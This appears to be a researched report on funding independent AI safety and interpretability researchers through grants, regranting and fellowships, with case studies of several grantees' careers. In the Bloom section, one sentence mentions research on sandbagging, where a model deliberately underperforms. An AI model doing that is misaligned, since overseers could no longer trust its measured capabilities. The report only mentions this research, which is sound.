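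Mainstream machine learning researchers also post preprints long before a conference accepts them, so academics and independent researchers differ less in timing than in who reads their early drafts. Readers of LessWrong are more likely to share an author's assumptions. The Alignment Forum has a narrower membership, since new members have to earn the trust of existing ones, and a professional job in alignment isn't enough to qualify. A specialist in natural language processing could point out a duplicated method on LessWrong, but only if they read the site.

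The 2023 sparse autoencoder paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives some support to both sides. It first appeared without a proper account of earlier academic work, as the critics would expect, but a reader on the Alignment Forum pointed this out. Similarly, a LessWrong commenter found the main weakness in Greenspan and Wynroe's study of attention heads. Open comment can therefore work as review, sometimes quickly, but it is less dependable because nobody has to read a post and its author doesn't have to answer comments.

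Trainees also have practical reasons to go through peer review. It gives them a credential that employers and PhD programmes outside the safety community recognize, and a weak publication record was the obstacle many of the winter 2023–24 fellows still faced. By 2025, about a third of the alumni in MATS's table reported a paper at a top conference.

The shortage of supervisors has also brought the two communities closer. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had led some academics in natural language processing to take up mechanistic interpretability. A student with such an adviser is more likely to know the older literature and to have someone to explain how to write for a conference.

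### Turning posts into papers

The LTFF gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid a $40,000 grant, administered by the research organization FAR AI, to move research on activation addition from a forum into the academic literature. Activation addition steers a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations as it runs. The team had already described the main results in LessWrong posts about a maze-solving network and about GPT2-XL, a language model from OpenAI. The grant let them work with outside writers on versions for academic readers.

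According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund's managers thought the research was good and that academic criticism would make the field more rigorous. They also hoped to attract more machine learning researchers to alignment. The grant was partly a test of whether outside writers could turn good posts into papers, so that senior alignment researchers wouldn't have to spend much time learning academic conventions.

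The managers mainly worried that better control over a model's output could make AI products more profitable and so speed up the development of more powerful systems. Linchuan Zhang guessed that the fund had made the right decision, but said its managers often found such trade-offs difficult.

The project produced two preprints, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* and *Activation Addition*, on steering language models. Zhang believed that neither had been formally published at a conference or in a journal when the payout report came out. Writing up the finished research cost $20,000 per preprint, or three months of a typical LTFF stipend. Few independent researchers could afford to pay someone else that much to write their papers.

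## Grantees' accounts and the argument over funding individuals

A few grantees have described what it was like to live on a stipend, which surveys of how many former trainees work in AI safety can't show. Their accounts also bear on a long-running disagreement among funders over whether it is better to pay people directly or to build organizations that employ them.

### Bloom's change of direction

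Around the start of 2024, Joseph Bloom told his funders in a progress report on Manifund that his research had gone more slowly than he expected. He was studying decision transformers as a simple stand-in for language models, hoping to learn how a network represents its goals. He and Jay Bailey spent about three months on a model that moves around a small grid. They first tried to trace its circuits, the groups of components that carry out particular computations, and got several negative results. The model spread its processing over many components, and Bloom's intuitions about superposition from earlier research proved partly wrong. By October they had found and altered the model's internal representations of the grid.

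Bloom then worked with Matthew Watkins on how GPT-J, an open language model, can spell words that it receives as whole tokens. They found directions in the model's token embeddings that correspond to individual letters. When they used these directions to delete a letter from a word's embedding, the model predicted a later letter from the same word. Bloom took this as a warning that researchers who find a concept inside a model may still be unable to predict the effect of changing it.

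Neither post attracted much attention on LessWrong. Some researchers liked the work but thought the slow progress might be a reason to change topic. Bloom didn't feel he could claim to have "moved the needle" much. He had bet that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be, so starting with simpler models gained him less than he had hoped.

Bloom then switched to sparse autoencoders, with the agreement of his two main backers and of Neel Nanda. By the time of the report he had spent two months on the new topic and built his own training software from a few open-source libraries. A computational biologist by training, he thought sparse autoencoders were to neural networks roughly what DNA sequencing is to cell biology. He released the GPT-2 Small dictionaries in February 2024. Many people used the dictionaries and the software, while few people had used his work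 on the original topic.

The switch also made Bloom less independent. Nanda supervised the new research through MATS and expected his mentees to publish academic papers. Bloom then co-founded Decode Research, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* listed as his affiliation in January 2025. He is now Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS's profile *Joseph Bloom*. His team has published research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. He has also mentored a study of feature absorption at LASR, a research programme. In a job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the institute offers his team engineers whose whole job is to build tools and scale up experiments, which Bloom did on his own as a grantee.

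### Bussmann's two-month trial

Bart Bussmann tried out independent research for two months in 2023 on an LTFF grant. The trial covered alignment research in general, not mainly interpretability. Bussmann picked an open problem in one subfield after another, worked on each for a week or two, and tracked feelings of hope and progress.

Bussmann loved the freedom, and compared it with what academics hope to have once they get tenure or retire. Making progress was also easier than Bussmann had expected, and often happened within a few weeks. Writing code and running experiments took less time than planned, while deciding what to do next and writing up results took much more.

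The same freedom caused the difficulties. Nobody set the topic or could confirm that a day's work was enough, and it was easy to feel guilty about taking time off at donors' expense. After a month of working from home, Bussmann got a desk in a local effective altruism office, which helped a great deal. Colleagues there insisted on breaks, sympathized when a project was stuck, and gave quick feedback.

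After the first month, Bussmann wanted to continue beyond the trial and applied to Lightspeed Grants, which rejected the application. Facing a period without income after the trial, Bussmann signed up with a food delivery service to pay the rent by delivering pizzas, and planned to enter a machine learning competition for the prize money.

Bussmann's prospects improved a great deal after that. In a later testimonial, Bussmann, by then working full-time on mechanistic interpretability, recalled first getting hands-on experience with it at an Apart Research hackathon. ML Anthology's entry for Bussmann lists four papers on sparse autoencoders from 2024 and 2025, including BatchTopK and two at major conferences. MATS counts Bussmann as one of the two fellows behind the Matryoshka paper. Noa Nabeshima, who co-wrote it, probably had money from the Lightspeed round that had rejected Bussmann.

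### Wentworth and Möhn

Two other accounts describe grant-funded independent research, although neither writer worked mainly on interpretability. John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agency, reported earning about $90,000 in 2021 in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* and called independent research "an awesome job". Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and received a first grant in late 2019.

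Wentworth argued that alignment had no agreed way of framing its problems, so it needed independent researchers who weren't committed to the strategies of senior ones. These researchers had to do a lot of reading and explaining, because they couldn't assume that readers shared their starting point. Experienced researchers also ignored most posts they didn't find promising, and Wentworth advised newcomers to write to them directly for feedback.

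This argument fits interpretability less well. By 2024, researchers working on sparse autoencoders shared a method, software and a set of small models, and much of the useful work improved or tested what others had made. For that kind of work, freedom from an existing agenda matters less, and having colleagues who know the agenda matters more.

Richard Möhn quit after four years and explained why in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). The researcher Paul Christiano had funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn settled on $5,000 a month, from which he paid his own social insurance and tried to save for periods without funding. His results weren't good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and the LTFF and a second fund then turned down his applications.

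Möhn drew a diagram of how his problems made one another worse. He needed money to free up time, time to get results, and results and professional relationships to get more money. He lived in southern Japan, far from the main centres of alignment research, and for family reasons he didn't want to move. AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't raise the money to support himself while it ran.

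Möhn blamed himself more than the funders. He had tried to produce results and get hired before he had learned enough machine learning, and had moved between topics so often that each project started from scratch. In a reply to a reader, he wished for a patient mentor with time for a weekly video call, and said he still didn't know how to find one. MATS, which started about two years later, promises its fellows roughly that kind of mentorship. Möhn took a software job, but by October 2020 he was helping to run admissions for the next AI Safety Camp.

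### Where the authors of the 2023 paper went

The first sparse autoencoder paper from grantees had five authors, whose careers have since diverged. Hoagy Cunningham is the clearest example of a grantee who went on to work for a company. By May 2024 Cunningham was at Anthropic and had helped Templeton and colleagues apply sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet.

Aidan Ewart was still a mathematics student at the University of Bristol in February 2024. Ewart once received a small part-time stipend and, in *Aidan Ewart*, described doing independent research "in my free time". According to Coefficient Giving's *Aidan Ewart*, Ewart later became an Anthropic Fellow and joined the foundation's technical AI safety team in January 2026. Coefficient Giving is the field's largest philanthropic funder.

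Logan Smith has stayed closest to the original way of working. An LTFF database entry lists another six-month stipend for him, of $40,000 in the third quarter of 2024, to find circuits with sparse autoencoders. The entry is reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *6 month salary for further pursuing sparse autoencoders for automatic feature finding*. In *Logan Riggs Smith*, he names no employer and says he is still trying to solve "ambitious" interpretability, which means explaining a model's mechanisms completely.

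Smith now changes the model instead of analysing an ordinary one. A standard layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a function such as ReLU, and multiplies by another matrix. Smith's preferred layer multiplies the input by each of two matrices, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and then applies the last matrix. Without the ReLU, a researcher can study the whole network using linear algebra. Smith admits that this is still very hard, and can't yet interpret a network of this type as large as GPT-2 Small.

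In a proposal to supervise fellows at the Pivotal programme, *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages [Project Proposal]*, Smith therefore starts with artificial languages whose rules are known. In one of them, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70 per cent of the time, "helps" 20 per cent and "finds" 10 per cent. Another rule makes "at" follow "big" if "beach" appeared a few words earlier. Smith could see both kinds of rule in the trained network's weights.

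Robert Huben reported on the blog *From AI to ZI* in March 2024 that sparse autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 features of the board in a network trained to play Othello. As of November 2025, the blog's last post was from June 2024 and discussed Anthropic's new results. Huben may have left research or just stopped blogging. Lee Sharkey, the only one of the five with a salaried research post in 2023, was still at Apollo Research in January 2025.

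Of the four authors who had grants, one joined a company, one joined a funder, one continued doing independent research, and one dropped out of public view. The group is unusually successful, since all four worked on a paper that became well known.

### Cost and speed

Supporters of grants to individuals argue first that funding them costs little. In one application on Manifund, someone who had analysed the first layer of GPT-2 Small asked for $10,000 to cover four months: $3,000 for rent, $2,000 for food, $1,000 for computing, and $4,000 for taxes and everything else. This works out to $2,500 a month, well under half the LTFF's typical rate. By comparison, the standard package that Marius Hobbhahn proposed for new safety organizations in 2023 was $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year.

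The comparison makes the stipend look better than it is, because Hobbhahn's figure includes an office, equipment and computing power. An independent researcher has to do without these or get them from someone else. Bloom's grants, for example, didn't pay for Nanda's supervision. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, an independent researcher estimated that a proper test of one change to an autoencoder's design can easily cost more than $1,000. The benchmark's scores are noisy, so each test needs several random seeds and sparsity levels. The researcher called this "prohibitive" for someone who isn't already confident of a clear result. The Manifund applicant's entire four-month computing budget would have paid for at most one such test.

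Grants to individuals can also be quick, though Manifund's best example comes from outside interpretability. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker paid Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. Long would otherwise have spent that time applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Claude Opus 4.

The LTFF was less dependable. When Asya Bergal stepped down as its chair in 2023, she apologized to applicants for delays. A typical reply took about a month, but the average over the fund's history was 54 days because a few people had waited far longer. Most of the managers had other jobs and gave the fund three to ten hours a week. Bussmann had to look for delivery work while waiting for a grant decision, whereas an organization can usually keep paying its staff.

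### Freedom to change direction

Bloom's case is good evidence that a grantee can change topic easily. He needed the consent of two funders and a mentor, and his new work proved much more useful than the old. Researchers at companies may face more obstacles than grantees, who can post results the day they are ready. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, mostly for how they would look, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect the company to approve.

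Freedom also lets people keep working on a topic that others are leaving. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain models completely. Smith hasn't, and is exploring a design that neither company has prioritized. If complete explanations turn out to be possible, a few people outside the companies will have kept working on them.

But companies can change direction too, and DeepMind and Anthropic moved whole teams when they did. Individuals may also change at the wrong time. Möhn thought he had changed topic too often, whereas Bloom had advice from other researchers before he switched and a supervisor afterwards. Both men were free to choose their topics, so the advice probably partly explains the difference in outcome.

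Another argument for keeping researchers out of companies came from an online debate over whether to fund people before projects. One participant argued that jobs at AI companies had drawn many alignment researchers into making AI more capable, and that academic jobs tempted others to chase prestige. In the participant's view, independent researchers and very small organizations produce most of the best work, even though many individuals never make progress. However, the participant's examples were Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, each then a team of three or four, which support the case for small groups but provide little evidence about people working alone.

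### Talent that institutions miss

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Anyone can know only so many researchers well, so a part-time regrantor is likely to have noticed a few good people whom a foundation has overlooked. Manifund also expects regranting to be easier to expand than a foundation, since it can give a new regrantor a small budget and increase it if the first grants go well.

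Some of these grants went to people with no other support. A researcher named Kunvar was paying for an autoencoder project himself when he applied on Manifund for more computing power to expand it. Marcus Abramovitch, who had also backed Bloom and Neuronpedia, gave $8,500 and said afterwards that Kunvar's ambitious agenda could lead to exciting papers.

The objection is that regrantors mostly find people they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger. A former LTFF manager, explaining why they had not returned to the fund, said they had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. When funders and researchers share friends and offices, they may also share mistaken ideas about which topics deserve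 money. Transformer describes that risk for AI safety as a whole, including its nonprofit organizations, so giving the money to institutions instead wouldn't remove it.

Bussmann's career complicates the argument for both sides. Lightspeed Grants, which chose evaluators partly for their networks, missed Bussmann, who went on to publish at two leading conferences. Bussmann entered the field through a hackathon and a training programme. Open programmes can therefore find people whom funders of individuals overlook, but they too reject far more applicants than they accept. Transformer reports that applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's.

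### Isolation and feedback

Almost every account of independent research mentions loneliness or a lack of feedback, even those by people who enjoyed it. Möhn never knew whether his research was useful, whereas in software he could tell whether a program worked. Feedback may be somewhat easier to get in interpretability, because an experiment on a small model produces a result within hours. But Bloom spent months getting negative results before other researchers' comments helped persuade him to move on.

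When LTFF managers paid $40,680 towards Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford, they compared Mukobi with typical MATS graduates applying for stipends. Zhang and colleagues explain that the managers thought a master's student ran less personal risk than an independent researcher, because a university offers more social support and protection for mental health. They also expected Mukobi to get less mentorship relevant to alignment than someone on a MATS extension.

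Another LTFF manager wrote that independent research is a trap for some people, who waste their talent and have a bad time. The manager still supported many such grants and was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school. A critic replied that a PhD can waste more of someone's life because it lasts several times as long, and suggested telling grantees plainly that they may stop at any time and return the remaining money. The manager thought the fund had done this a few times. Telling grantees this takes almost no effort and might help someone in Möhn's position leave sooner.

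A desk in a shared office is also cheap, and it relieved much of Bussmann's isolation, but it doesn't replace a supervisor. Bloom and Bussmann both did their best-known work with Nanda, so their success is better evidence for combining grants with mentorship than for grants alone.

### Income and families

Hobbhahn's main complaint was that stipends deter many potential researchers. He argued that almost nobody with a family or an established career would accept the risk, and that many people at technology companies would join a safety organization but wouldn't work alone on a short grant. In his experience, women were less willing than men to do independent research, which made the field's gender imbalance worse. He said this was anecdotal and that he hadn't looked into it.

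Wentworth had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion two years earlier. The field had recruited mostly undergraduates, partly because they would work for very little, and Wentworth hoped that larger grants would now attract older people with more knowledge. A postgraduate or adjunct professor could probably earn more from alignment grants than from a university. Both writers could be right about different people, since $80,000 a year is a raise for an adjunct but a large pay cut for an engineer at Google. Either could find it hard to support children on money that runs out in six months.

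Money was also easier to get in 2021 than in 2023. Bloom went from one funder to the next for about a year and a half without a long break, which took both skill and luck. Karvonen, a more recent example, combined several sources of money. According to a 2025 CV, Karvonen started at MATS in April 2024, got a one-year grant for independent research, worked as a machine learning consultant for about five months, and then returned to MATS under a different mentor. Karvonen published three first-author conference papers during this period. Not everyone can find consulting work on the side, but a one-year grant is easier to plan around than a six-month one.

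Funders haven't published figures on how many grantees have children or how many people with families decide not to apply. The argument about exclusion is plausible and fits Möhn's story, but nobody has measured the effect. Longer grants would probably reduce it, but funders would have to support fewer people or commit more money before seeing results.

### Grants or organizations

Hobbhahn called independent research a "band-aid" on a much bigger problem, which was that safety organizations weren't growing fast enough to employ everyone who was good enough. He had just founded Apollo Research, and he thought its applicants alone could fill a handful of new organizations. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them, though he had no solid method for the estimate. He also warned readers that being a founder biased him.

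Several LTFF managers seem to have had similar preferences. Thomas Larsen, for example, advised Bloom to look for a job. But even as a temporary fix, a grant was worth having for the many applicants in 2023 who would otherwise have had to leave the field.

The careers in this section support Hobbhahn's view that independent research is usually temporary. Cunningham, Ewart and Bloom all moved to organizations. So did Bilal Chughtai, another LTFF grantee, who was at Apollo Research by January 2025 and later worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind. But their time on grants seems to have helped them get these positions, and some of what they made during that time became standard tools for others.

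Individual grants can also help start organizations. Hobbhahn advised founders to begin as a group of two to five people with independent funding, work together for about half a year, and expand if it went well. Decode Research grew partly out of Bloom's and Johnny Lin's separately funded projects. In that case, a funder that supported only established organizations would have had no one to fund until the most useful early work was done.

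### Successes chosen in hindsight

When Manifund sought funding for its 2026 programme, it cited six past successes, including Bloom and Neuronpedia. A staff member had asked Claude to rank the platform's grants in retrospect, and Manifund chose the top five and the eighth. It reasoned that where a few grants produce most of the benefit, a few successes can prove the value of the whole programme.

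The reasoning is sound if the successes are large enough and depended on the grants. Manifund treats its $143,000 for Timaeus as if it were a share in a company. On that basis, the money grew 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the programme has cost since it began. However, the growth comes from Coefficient Giving's later grant to the organization Timaeus merged with. That grant shows that another funder was impressed, but it doesn't show that the research was useful.

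The six examples are also weak evidence for funding individuals. They total about $741,000, of which only the $32,200 for Bloom and Long (about 4 per cent) paid individual researchers for their time. Most of the rest went to young organizations. The examples are better evidence for letting well-informed people give small sums early than for any view about who should receive them.

Several funders can count the same success. The LTFF, Manifund and Lightspeed Grants all paid Bloom, and MATS lists him among its alumni. The LTFF highlighted the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues to its donors, while MATS presents it on its website as the output of a MATS fellow. Each of them helped, but if one had refused, another might have helped instead, as happened when Bussmann found a way to continue without Lightspeed.

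People whose grant-funded work failed have little reason to write about it. Möhn did, and one reader thanked him because open accounts of failure help others understand what they are signing up for. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, was interviewing people starting careers in AI safety and guessed that most would quit after a few years unless they got better support. Few of those who quit are likely to have published an explanation.

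Bloom and Bussmann wrote their accounts before they knew how things would turn out, so hindsight distorts them less than it does Manifund's list. Bloom admitted slow progress, and Bussmann had no income by the end of the account. If they had stopped there, their records would have looked much like Möhn's, and a funder judging them then could reasonably have counted both grants as failures. It may therefore take two or three years to tell whether a stipend was worthwhile, far longer than the stipend lasts.

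Manifund publishes a dashboard of all its regrants, including the less famous ones, so anyone could look up every individual the platform paid in 2023, Kunvar among them, and find out what each has done since. This would be harder for the LTFF because some of its grantees asked for anonymity.
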